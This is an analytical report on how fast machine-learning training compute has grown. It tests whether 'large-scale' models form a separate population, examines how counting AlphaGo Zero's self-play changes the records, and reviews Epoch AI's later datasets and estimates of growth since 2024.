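Another reader suspected that Sevilla and colleagues had simply relabeled the models that used the most compute each year. In response, the team repeated the analysis with lower thresholds and added the results to the paper. Their summary, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, presents this check as an answer to whether the large-scale trend is just noise.

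But every version of the check divides the models into an upper and a lower group, so it always produces two trends. Testing whether there are two populations requires working out what the same cuts would produce if there were only one population.

If log compute followed a single bell curve around the trend, the share of models above the 0.76 threshold would be about the same as in the paper (22% instead of 24%). The upper group would average 1.34 standard deviations above the trend and the rest 0.38 below it, so the two averages would be 1.72 standard deviations apart:

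expected gap = 1.72 × 1.35 OOM = 2.3 OOM

That is a factor of about 200. Sevilla and colleagues describe the large-scale models as two to three orders of magnitude above the others, and their two fitted lines are 2.3 OOM apart halfway through the period. The next table repeats the calculation for all three thresholds. Each "found" gap is the average of the distances between the fitted lines at the start and end of the period.

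| Threshold | Large-scale models expected | Large-scale models found | Gap expected | Gap found | Large-scale doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 19 | 20 | 2.3 OOM | 2.4 OOM | 10.3 months |
| 0.60 | 23 | 26 | 2.3 OOM | 2.3 OOM | 10.7 months |
| 0.54 | 24 | 32 | 2.2 OOM | 2.3 OOM | 11.6 months |

The expected and actual gaps agree within 0.1 OOM at every threshold. The expected and actual numbers of models agree less well at the lowest threshold, but the extra models lie just below the original cutoff, where there would be few or no models if the large-scale models formed a separate cluster.

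The result does not depend much on assuming a bell curve. If models were spread evenly across a range of log compute, the upper group would contain 28% of them and the averages would be 1.73 standard deviations apart, almost the same as before.

An even spread may also be fairly realistic. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) found no standard distribution that clearly fits the notable models in Epoch AI's database. But they did find that in each year from 2017 to 2023, models in one size range received, in total, about ten times as much compute as models a tenth of their size. Since each of the larger models also needs ten times as much compute, this pattern implies roughly equal numbers of models in each range, with no separate cluster at the top. This is only indirect evidence, because the largest models dominate the totals. Kumar and Manning also excluded the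 AlphaGo systems as outliers from part of their analysis.

The size of the large-scale group and its distance from the rest are therefore not evidence of two populations. They don't rule out two populations either, because the calculation uses the scatter of the combined data. Two groups 2.3 OOM apart, with 24% of the models in the upper one and a scatter of about 0.93 OOM within each, would also have a combined scatter of 1.35 OOM.

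The data from before 2016 offer some support for this alternative. By the same method, the scatter among the 20 earlier models was only about 1 OOM, close to the 0.93 that two groups would require. The original population may have kept its spread while a second one appeared above it, or a single population may have widened as more laboratories began to publish and more fields adopted deep learning. The increase in scatter is a little under two standard errors, so it may not be real.

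### The gap between the trends narrows

The narrowing gap between the large-scale and regular-scale lines does not fit the simplest single-population model. If the scatter stayed constant, cutting one population at a fixed Z-score would give two parallel lines. Instead, the large-scale line is about 1,300 times higher than the regular-scale line in 2016 but only 30 times higher in early 2022.

A separate, slower-growing trend would explain this, but it could not continue for long. At the fitted rates, the two trend lines would meet in mid-2027, after which the typical large-scale model would use less compute than the typical regular-scale one. This is impossible by definition, because a large-scale model must use more compute than most of its neighbours. Either the growth rates would have to change, or the estimated difference between them is partly an artefact.

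There are good reasons to suspect that the separate large-scale trend is an artefact. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raise the early part of the large-scale line, and models published near the end of the data could meet the cutoff more easily. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the trends could also be noise.

Epoch AI found a much smaller difference in 2024, when it used more data and an earlier starting date. Among models from 2010 to May 2024, the compute of those selected by the 0.76 threshold grew 3.7-fold a year, compared with 4.1-fold for all notable models. In the 2022 paper, the figure for large-scale models was only 2.3-fold a year. The 2024 figure includes the fast growth before 2016, so it does not prove that the earlier estimate was wrong for its period. But it shows that selecting models by this rule does not always produce a markedly slower trend.

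Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that training costs also grew more slowly for large-scale systems (0.2 OOM a year) than for all systems (0.49 OOM a year). It derived these costs mostly from the compute data, so they are not independent confirmation.

### How to test for two populations

The most direct test would compare one population with a mixture of two:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t + g × L + noise

L is 1 for a large-scale model and 0 for any other, and g is the gap between the groups. The researcher would estimate the gap and the share of large-scale models from the data instead of assigning the labels beforehand. With 79 models, these two extra parameters raise the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) penalty by 8.7 points, so the mixture would have to improve the fit by more than that to be preferred. A fuller version could give each group its own slope.

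Standard significance tests do not work well here because a mixture with no gap between its two groups is identical to a single population, whatever share of models is classified as large. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating thousands of datasets from a single population, fitting the mixture to each, and counting how often it improves on the single-population fit by at least as much as it does in the real data.

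Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, ran a similar simulation of parameter counts after noticing that few models had between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. They fitted a single exponential trend with bell-shaped scatter in log size, generated 10,000 artificial datasets of 238 models, and in each dataset recorded the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. Under this single trend, a gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

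That probability is less convincing than it looks. It rose to 0.02 when they used only language models and to 0.23 for models in their mixed "other" category. Their simulation also assumed one growth rate for seven decades, although they found that growth had risen from 0.1 to 0.9 OOM a year around 2018, so the simulated data could differ from the real data for reasons unrelated to a gap. They also chose the test after noticing the gap, which makes a small probability less surprising.

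The gap also shrank as new models appeared, from a full order of magnitude at first to 0.54 orders of magnitude in 2022. Villalobos and colleagues warned that dividing a small sample by both date and size risked overfitting. They saw a small matching gap in the training compute of language models, but it appeared after GPT-3 in 2020, so it is not evidence for a split in late 2015.

A mixture test on training compute could find separate groups where there is only one. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* explains that a mixture can fit better than a single bell curve either because the groups are real or because several bell curves together approximate one oddly shaped population. The researcher should therefore also compare the mixture with single distributions that are skewed or flat-topped.

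Another option is to look for two peaks in the models' distances from the trend. *Good things peak in pairs*, a note on measures of two-peakedness, recommends Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak. It suggests also using a coefficient based on the distribution's shape, since neither method is fully reliable.

Two separate groups can produce a single peak if they overlap enough. If the smaller group contains 24% of the models and both groups have the same standard deviation, their averages must be about 2.9 standard deviations apart before a second peak appears. With a gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 0.93 within each group, they would be only 2.5 standard deviations apart. Two peaks would therefore support a separate large-scale trend, but a single peak would be only weak evidence against it.

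A simpler check would be to apply the original rule to earlier years. If the 20 models from 2010–2016 came from one population with a scatter of about one order of magnitude, splitting them at a threshold of 0.76 would create a "large-scale" group about 50 times above the rest. Evidence for a new trend in late 2015 would therefore have to show a clear change from that earlier pattern, not just a gap between the two groups.

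Researchers could also sort the models without looking at their compute, by using budgets or internal plans from before training to identify the projects that companies treated as flagships. They could then check whether these projects used far more compute than other models and whether they first appeared in late 2015. However, such budgets and plans are rarely public. Sorting by developer is easier. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, but then kept only each company's largest models. Those data can show how fast a company's largest models grew, but not whether they were separate from its smaller ones.

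## How counting AlphaGo's self-play changes the picture

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero shaped the large-scale trend more than any other systems, but their training compute depends on what counts as training. Both programs learned from games they played against themselves. AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP including those games, roughly 500 times more than the 6 × 10^20 or so it used without them.

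Earlier analyses counted AlphaGo's self-play games. Epoch AI's current chart appears to leave them out, and in that chart AlphaGo no longer marks a jump in late 2015.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a Go position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program trains this network without any human games.

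Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a promising line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The moves that the simulations try most often are usually much stronger than the network's first choices. After the game, the program stores each position with its search results and the winner.

While some machines play, others train the network on those games to predict the search results and the winner from the position alone. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

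### Two totals for one training run

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days. Its network has one initial layer and 39 blocks of two layers each, with 256 filters per layer. Evaluating one position takes about 3.3 × 10^10 operations, and training on it takes three times as many, or about 10^11.

Silver and colleagues report 3.1 million training batches of 2,048 positions each:

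learning = 3.1 million × 2,048 × 10^11 ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

The self-play total uses the program's 29 million games and the 211 moves per game assumed in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*:

self-play = 29 million × 211 × 1,600 × 3.3 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The ratio of about 500 does not depend on the size of the network, because the program uses the same network for playing and learning. It played about 6.1 billion moves and learned from about 6.3 billion positions (some of them more than once), which is roughly one position per move. Choosing a move takes up to 1,600 network evaluations, and learning from a position takes as much compute as three.

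The self-play total is less certain than the learning total. *Zero performance*, a post on a computer Go mailing list, also infers 1,600 evaluations per move from the paper, but guesses about 200 moves per game. Several features of the program could lower the total. It resigned clearly lost games early, except in a tenth of games, which it played to the end as a check. It kept part of each search for the next move, and stored results for reuse when different move orders led to the same position.

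The program tested a new version of the network after every 1,000 batches by playing 400 games against the best earlier version. These tests add about 1.2 million games, or 4%. Even if the true self-play total were half the estimate, it would still be about 250 times the learning total.

### How the recorded figures changed

In 2018, OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Training the network without generating the self-play games would have taken only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total, so OpenAI must have included the compute used to play the games. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) still listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 10^23 FLOP.

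Epoch AI's current chart gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, 3.4 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Master and 1.1 × 10^20 for AlphaZero. The AlphaGo Zero figure is at least 150 times lower than in 2024, and the AlphaGo Master figure is at least 290 times lower. The chart also dates AlphaGo Master to October 2017, when Silver and colleagues first described it, instead of January 2017, when it beat leading professionals online.

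Epoch AI does not explain the change in its changelog, and its guide to estimating compute does not mention self-play. The new figures most likely leave out the compute used to play the games. If AlphaGo Zero's network had 40 full blocks, as the main text of the paper implies, learning alone would take 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is exactly the figure in the chart.

AlphaZero's entry supports the same conclusion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero also learns entirely from self-play with search. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips and 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for its training. That is an average of about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP per chip, which one of AlexNet's graphics cards could complete in under four hours at peak speed. Most of the chips were probably generating games that the compute figure omits.

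### Are other systems counted the same way?

Epoch AI's chart does not show whether the figures for AlphaStar (1.1 × 10^23 FLOP) and OpenAI Five (6.7 × 10^22) include self-play, but counting it makes much less difference for them. Neither program searches ahead, so choosing an action takes one pass through the network instead of up to 1,600. If a program learns from each position once, playing adds only about a third to the compute used for learning.

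The ranking of these systems depends on whether self-play games are counted. AlphaStar used about 170 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in the current chart, but only a third as much if AlphaGo Zero's games are included. Epoch AI has also raised its estimate for AlphaStar since 2024, when Rahman and colleagues listed no game-playing systems after AlphaGo Zero that used more than 10^23 FLOP.

Counting self-play affects the totals for the earlier versions of AlphaGo differently. AlphaGo Fan's self-play games used a network that chose moves without searching, so they should add little to its total. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind used fast games played by the whole program, which could have added much more. The chart lists AlphaGo Lee at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, three times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but the two figures may have been counted differently.

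A clearer inconsistency involves NASv3, a Google system from 2016 that learned to design image networks. It proposed designs, trained a network from each one and used the results to improve its next proposals. OpenAI's estimate of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP covers the training of all 12,800 networks, each of which took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP is similar, so it must also include them. Training these networks produced the feedback that NASv3 learned from, just as self-play did for AlphaGo Zero.

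### The records without self-play

The table below lists successive record-setting models, based on Epoch AI's current chart and using only the largest system from any one day. The last column shows how much compute would have grown since the previous record if it had doubled every 5.7 months. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since last record | Expected growth |
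|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | September 2014 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 3.5× | 1.4× |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 4.7× | 1.0× |
| SNM-skip (language) | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 5.4× | 1.4× |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 1.3× | 3.3× |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 5.0× | 1.6× |
| GNMT (translation) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3.5× | 2.6× |
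| ResNeXt-101 (images) | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10^21 | 1.3× | 10× |
| Megatron-BERT (language) | September 2019 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 2.5× | 7.5× |
| T5-11B (language) | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.3× | 1.0× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8× | 2.3× |

AlphaGo Fan, where Sevilla and colleagues began the large-scale trend, used only 1.3 times as much compute as SNM-skip had ten months earlier, a smaller increase than the general trend would predict. AlphaGo Lee was a bigger step, but from SNM-skip to GNMT the record rose 22-fold in 22 months, not far above the 14-fold rise expected from the general trend. The record had risen suddenly earlier, growing almost 90-fold between June and December 2014.

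That earlier date depends on uncertain estimates for two language systems, Seq2Seq and SNM-skip. OpenAI's figure for Seq2Seq is about a seventh of Epoch AI's, and the 2022 record line ended at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure for SNM-skip. Without these two systems, the record before AlphaGo Fan would be 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, set by a Microsoft image network in February 2015. AlphaGo Fan would then be 16 times higher than the previous record, while the trend predicts 2.6 times, so a roughly sixfold jump above the trend would reappear in late 2015.

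The jump disappears mainly because the chart includes larger systems from 2014. Leaving out self-play has little effect here because it barely changes the estimate for AlphaGo Fan. Counting self-play games creates a separate jump in 2017, because it puts AlphaGo Zero's compute at almost 50 times that of GNMT a year earlier.

Counting self-play does change the later slowdown. With it included, AlphaGo Zero would hold the record for training compute until August 2021, when the language model Jurassic-1-Jumbo slightly exceeded it. Lyzhov noticed this near-halt. Without self-play, AlphaGo Zero never holds the record, and GPT-3's compute is almost 480 times AlphaGo Zero's, rather than about equal to it.

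A slowdown remains, but it starts a year earlier. The record for training compute rose only 3.3-fold between GNMT in September 2016 and Megatron-BERT three years later, whereas doubling every 5.7 months would have raised it 77-fold. By GPT-3, it had risen 47-fold since GNMT, well short of the 210-fold increase expected at that rate.

Epoch AI's compute figure for GNMT probably includes a guess by OpenAI, which multiplied its hardware estimate by about 32 because Google's production system had trained on far more data than the research version. Epoch AI's figure matches the result. Without the multiplier, GNMT would not have set a record, but growth would still look slow because Megatron-BERT used only 12 times as much compute as AlphaGo Lee had almost four years earlier.

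OpenAI's fast growth rate for the years before 2018 depends heavily on the same choices about how to count a few systems. Without self-play, growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies a doubling time of 5.8 months instead of 3.4, close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for a longer period. Growth from AlexNet to GNMT still implies a doubling time of 3.5 months, but this rises to about 5.5 without GNMT's multiplier.

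Excluding self-play also makes AlphaGo Zero much less extreme compared with its contemporaries. Among the 87 systems in the chart published within two years of it, its Z-score is about 1.1 without self-play and 2.4 with it. Both scores are above the 0.76 threshold for large-scale models, but AlphaZero, at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, falls below it.

Starting the chart in 2010 hides an even larger problem with using records to date the speed-up. Epoch AI's data on training clusters include two language models from June 2007, which used 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The larger used three times as much compute as AlexNet, and no system in the chart exceeded it until January 2013. If these estimates are right, the record did not double in those five and a half years, which include both 2010 and 2012. The speed-up in ordinary notable models could still have begun during that period, but the records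 would not show it.

### What should count as training compute

The best reason to include self-play in the compute total is that AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without it. DeepMind could not prepare the games in advance, because they came from the network it was training. Silver and colleagues describe the search as part of the training loop, and the program needed it for every new batch of games. Self-play is therefore part of the final training run.

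Counting self-play also reflects the hardware a developer needs. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* found that the chips for learning cost little compared with those for playing. A count of learning alone would give AlphaGo Zero the same compute as a network of the same size that had learned from the same number of human positions, even though AlphaGo Zero's developer needed hundreds of times as much computing.

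The case for leaving out self-play is that it keeps the count consistent with other kinds of training. Nobody counts the work that went into the photographs AlexNet was trained on, or the human games used to train AlphaGo Fan. A learning-only count treats all data as given and measures only the compute used to learn from it. It also avoids counting the same games more than once. Silver and colleagues, for example, trained four networks on two million stored games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run to compare the networks' designs. Adding the compute used to generate those games to each network's total would count it four times.

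One workable rule is to count the compute used to generate data only if the model generates that data during its own training. This would add the compute for self-play games to AlphaGo Zero's total but not to the totals for the four comparison networks.

Whether to count self-play also depends on the question. A test of whether companies began to spend much more on flagship projects should include it, since DeepMind had to provide the hardware. The lower figure, which leaves self-play out, is better for comparing how much networks learned from their data. A trend line that includes NASv3's 12,800 trial networks but not AlphaGo Zero's games is poorly suited to either purpose.

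The same problem now affects language models. In an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI says that pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use substantial compute to generate synthetic data, train models on other models' outputs and teach them to reason. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* discusses a method in which a model uses extra compute to produce better answers and then learns to give them directly, which closely resembles how AlphaGo Zero was trained.

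*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists synthetic data generation among the costs that come before the final run. That classification fits data generated before training starts, but not data the model produces as it learns. If databases leave out the compute used to generate such data while developers rely on the data more, the databases will increasingly understate the growth of compute.

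Databases could record the compute used for learning and self-play separately. For AlphaGo Zero, a database could list 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for learning and about 3.2 × 10^23 for self-play, and researchers could then fit the trend with and without self-play. A March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data on DataHub has a separate field for compute used to generate synthetic training data, but only in its table of frontier models.

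## What later and larger datasets show

Since 2022, researchers have studied the compute trend with three to four times as many models from 2010 onward as Sevilla and colleagues had. They found that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that growth among the largest models slowed around 2018. Neither result helps to decide whether the speed-up began in 2010 or 2012, because these analyses cover only the fast period, not the slow one before it.

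### Lohn's test for a slowdown

Lohn wanted to know whether rising costs were already holding back the largest models. He took Epoch AI's data as of November 2023 and kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. He compared a straight line with one that bends to a shallower slope. The bent line scored better on the Bayesian Information Criterion by 32 points, far more than the 5 to 10 he counts as strong evidence.

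He also puts the chance that the straight line is better at one in fifty million. This figure comes from the Akaike Information Criterion, a score similar to BIC but with a smaller penalty for extra parameters. If the kink adds two parameters (its date and the change in slope), the two scores together imply a sample of only about 40 models.

Lohn's text gives no date for the kink, but Epoch AI describes the slowdown as starting after around 2017. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, probably influenced this result strongly. Epoch AI's data then still included its self-play games, which put it at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under Lohn's rule, every later model therefore needed at least 3 × 10^22 FLOP to qualify. By the estimates in Epoch AI's current chart, no model reached that level for the next two years, so the rule keeps the outlier and removes the ordinary large models of 2018 and most of 2019.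 Epoch AI criticised the rule as sensitive to outliers.

Lohn's other evidence is that the intervals between OpenAI's GPT models grew. GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that each new model used roughly 70 to 160 times as much compute as the one before. Growth in compute therefore slowed from about 700-fold a year to 50-fold and then 4.5-fold.

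But GPT-1 used about 1/480 as much compute as the largest model of its time, so OpenAI's training compute could grow very quickly while it caught up. GPT-3 set a record for training compute, and after that OpenAI's compute could grow only as fast as the record. The final rate of 4.5-fold a year is close to the general trend.

Lohn limited his conclusion to the most compute-intensive models. He thought that compute for all models might be growing more smoothly, but that this would be hard to test without a representative dataset.

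### Four curves for 333 models

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted four kinds of curve to the log compute of 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024. The first was a straight line, the second had a kink, and the third could change both level and slope at the break. The fourth was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising and compute would in theory become infinite on a particular date.

Epoch AI compared the curves in three ways. It calculated the BIC of each, repeated the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and used cross-validation to measure how well each curve predicts models it was not fitted to. For the cross-validation, it divided the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them, measured the errors on the tenth, and repeated this until it had tested every group.

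| Curve | BIC compared with straight line | Resamples in which it beat the straight line | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | – | – | 3.27 |
| Kinked | 6.2 worse | 42% | 3.27 |
| With a jump | 9.5 worse | 46% | 3.28 |
| Hyperbolic | 2.7 worse | 24% | 3.24 |

The straight line has the best BIC and rises 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). The best date for a kink is December 2018, but its interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023, which covers most of the period. The interval for growth after the kink runs from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year, because some resamples put the kink in late 2023 and leave only a few months of data to determine the later slope.

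The kink's 42% makes the comparison look closer than it was. A resample repeats some models and omits others, and a flexible curve can bend towards the repeated points. The results for the curve with a jump show this bias. In the original data it scored 9.5 points worse than the straight line, which is outside the 90% interval from the resamples (13.1 points better to 9.0 points worse).

The size of the BIC penalty could matter more. Epoch AI's BIC scores and significance tests agree only if the kink added three parameters, although a kinked line needs only two more than a straight one. If Epoch AI counted one too many, the kink's corrected score is only 0.4 points worse, effectively a tie. Alternatively, Epoch AI may have allowed a different amount of scatter on each side of the kink. The penalty would then be correct, but a change in scatter could improve the kink's score even if the growth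 rate stayed the same.

The straight line's better score is also weak evidence that growth was steady, because training compute varies so much among notable models. In cross-validation, predictions are typically off by about 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of roughly 60. With 333 evenly spaced models and that much scatter, a kink in the middle of the period would have to change the slope by 0.3 to 0.4 OOM a year to give a better BIC than the straight line. That is more than half of the fitted slope, so the test would miss most moderate changes in growth.

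### The slowdown around 2018

Frontier models, those among the ten largest when released, are much less scattered, which makes a change easier to detect. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to them rises 5.3-fold a year (4.9 to 5.7), but curves with a break fit better in every resample. The table shows how the results depend on the two outlying Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and on whether the curve is allowed to jump.

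| Go programs | Curve | BIC gain over straight line | Break (interval) | Yearly growth after break (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Kinked | 37.9 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) |
| Included | With a jump | 44.2 | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4× (3.7 to 5.3) |
| Excluded | Kinked | 20.9 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
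| Excluded | With a jump | 19.2 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8× (3.8 to 6.0) |

Epoch AI labels some of these intervals 80% in one place and 90% in another, so their exact meaning is uncertain.

The best date changes by only seven months across the four fits, but the later growth rate ranges from 3.3-fold to 4.8-fold. When the Go programs are included, the kink falls soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared, and the interval ends there. The two programs raise the end of the earlier line, which makes growth look faster before the kink and slower after it. Without them, the kinked line fits better than the line with a jump by only 1.7 points, too little to tell which is right.

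Epoch AI prefers the kinked fit without the Go programs, in which growth slows to 4.2-fold a year. It excluded these programs because they used most of their compute to generate data by playing games. The current chart appears to leave out that compute, and on its figures AlphaGo Zero would rank fifth at its release and AlphaGo Master tenth. There would be no obvious reason to exclude the Go programs from a new analysis that used these figures.

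Cross-validation supports the slowdown less strongly than BIC does. Without the Go programs, the kink lowers the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and a jump raises it to 0.54. Epoch AI found a similar conflict when it studied Google DeepMind's largest models separately. BIC favoured a break by 26 to 34 points, but the curves with a break predicted held-out models slightly worse than a straight line did, so Epoch AI kept the straight line. By the same test, the frontier kink is only slightly better than a straight line.

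The growth rates are more persuasive evidence of a slowdown. Training compute for frontier models grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020 (interval 5.9 to 8.0), well above the post-2018 rate in three of the four fits. In the fourth, which includes a jump and excludes the Go programs, the interval for the post-2018 rate just overlaps that range. Growth probably slowed, but when and by how much are uncertain.

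Epoch AI suggests that before 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly using small groups of chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the trend data alone are not enough to test it.

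Language models show a similar slowdown for a different reason. From June 2017 to May 2024, compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year, more than twice the growth factor for notable models overall. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed in about June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) and then continued at 5.0-fold a year (3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI thinks language models started small, grew quickly until they caught up with the largest models in other fields, and then grew at a similar rate. As with the GPT series, a change in one field's growth rate does not mean that growth changed across the industry.

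### From Z-scores to the ten largest models

Epoch AI now selects the ten largest models instead of using the Z-score rule from the 2022 paper. It considers this group simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to small models in the database. The new rule also gives much faster growth on the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, at 5.3-fold a year (4.9 to 5.7) compared with 3.7-fold (3.4 to 4.0) under the old one.

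One reason is that the new top-ten rule becomes more selective over time, while the Z-score rule takes roughly the top fifth of models from each period. The top-ten rule includes almost every model at first, because the first ten models in any dataset are always among the ten largest so far. If the ranking starts with Epoch AI's current chart, all 18 models from 2010 to 2012 qualify, but only 5 of the 22 from 2025 do. The early part of the trend therefore includes ordinary models, while the later part includes only unusually large ones.

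This makes early growth look faster, which could exaggerate the later slowdown. Researchers could reduce the problem by also ranking models against earlier systems, or by leaving the first few years out of the fit.

Epoch AI tested cutoffs from the top 5 to the top 20 and found growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year. A curve with a jump fit better than a straight line at every cutoff, so the result does not depend on using the top 10. But changing the cutoff does not remove the effect of starting the ranking in 2010. A top-five rule would still accept 14 of the 18 early models and only 4 of the 22 from 2025.

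The database's names for groups of large models can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the overview of the database's documentation, defines frontier models as the top ten at release. Epoch AI's page on data fields and one version of its page presenting the database define them as the top five.

"Large-scale" now means trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, whatever the year, a threshold that Epoch AI says some AI regulations use. AlphaGo Fan, the first large-scale model in the 2022 paper, used less than a hundredth of that. More models will pass a fixed threshold as compute grows, so it cannot show whether a separate group of unusually large models exists.

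### Why these data cannot date the speed-up

Epoch AI's 2024 data cannot be used to compare 2010 with 2012 as dates for the break, because they begin in 2010 and the comparison needs models from well before both dates. Epoch's search also allowed a break only where at least ten models lay on each side. The tenth model in the current chart dates from October 2011, so the same search on those data could consider a break at the start of 2012 but not in 2010.

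Even the 2012 date would be hard to test, because the ten models from 2010 and 2011 cannot show whether fast growth had already begun. A line fitted to them rises by 0.87 OOM a year, with a standard error of 0.45. The fast trend of about 0.63 OOM a year is well within one standard error of that slope, and the slow trend of 0.17 is only about 1.6 standard errors away.

The hyperbolic curve is a simple version of the smooth acceleration that Epoch AI suggested as an alternative to a break. For notable models, it scored only 2.7 BIC points worse than the straight line and had a slightly lower cross-validation error. For frontier models, it scored 37 to 39 points worse, as expected if their growth slowed.

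Epoch AI's estimates for notable models also rise as the data extend to later years:

| Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× (2.7 to 3.8) |
| 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) |
| 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× (4.3 to 5.2) |

The first and last intervals do not overlap, but the apparent acceleration may reflect a change in the kinds of models in the database. In the current chart, 12 of the 64 models from 2023 used less than 10^21 FLOP, compared with 2 of 54 from 2024 and none of the 22 from 2025.

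Small models probably still matter, but they have fewer ways to enter the sample while they are new, because citations take years to accumulate. Large models can qualify immediately by cost. Epoch AI's current threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. As new papers collect citations, some small recent models may join the notable set and lower the estimated growth rate.

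A smooth acceleration after 2010 would not show whether there was a break in 2010. Training compute could have accelerated gradually from the 1990s, or jumped in 2010 and accelerated again later. Only a fit that includes older systems could distinguish these possibilities.

### Growth since 2024

Epoch AI gives two growth rates with its current chart of notable models, 4.4-fold a year in the headline and 4.7-fold in the results table. The two are compatible because the headline rate lies within the interval for the table's rate. The headline may come from an earlier version of the data.

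Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models and calculates that, if this growth continued until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times as much compute. Its chart uses Epoch AI's data, so the two estimates are not independent.

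The largest models provide a rough check. In 2024, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and calculated how much compute the largest later models would have used if growth had been fourfold or fivefold a year. The table adds Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, with forecasts calculated for this report.

| Model | Forecast at 4× a year (FLOP) | Forecast at 5× a year (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
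|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

All three models fall between the two forecasts. Epoch AI already knew about the first two when it made the comparison, but Grok 4 came later, so it is a better test. It suggests the record grew closer to fourfold than fivefold a year.

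It is harder to tell what has happened since then. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but parts of the summary are out of date. For example, it lists a data center in New Carlisle as the world's largest, while Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard lists Colossus 2 in Memphis. The chart of notable models ends in September 2025.

Companies also disclose much less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that uses Epoch AI's database, counts 98 notable models from 2024 and 95 from 2025. Epoch AI's chart has compute estimates for 54 of the 2024 models and 22 of the 2025 models, although it covers only part of 2025. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Researchers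 need those figures to estimate compute.

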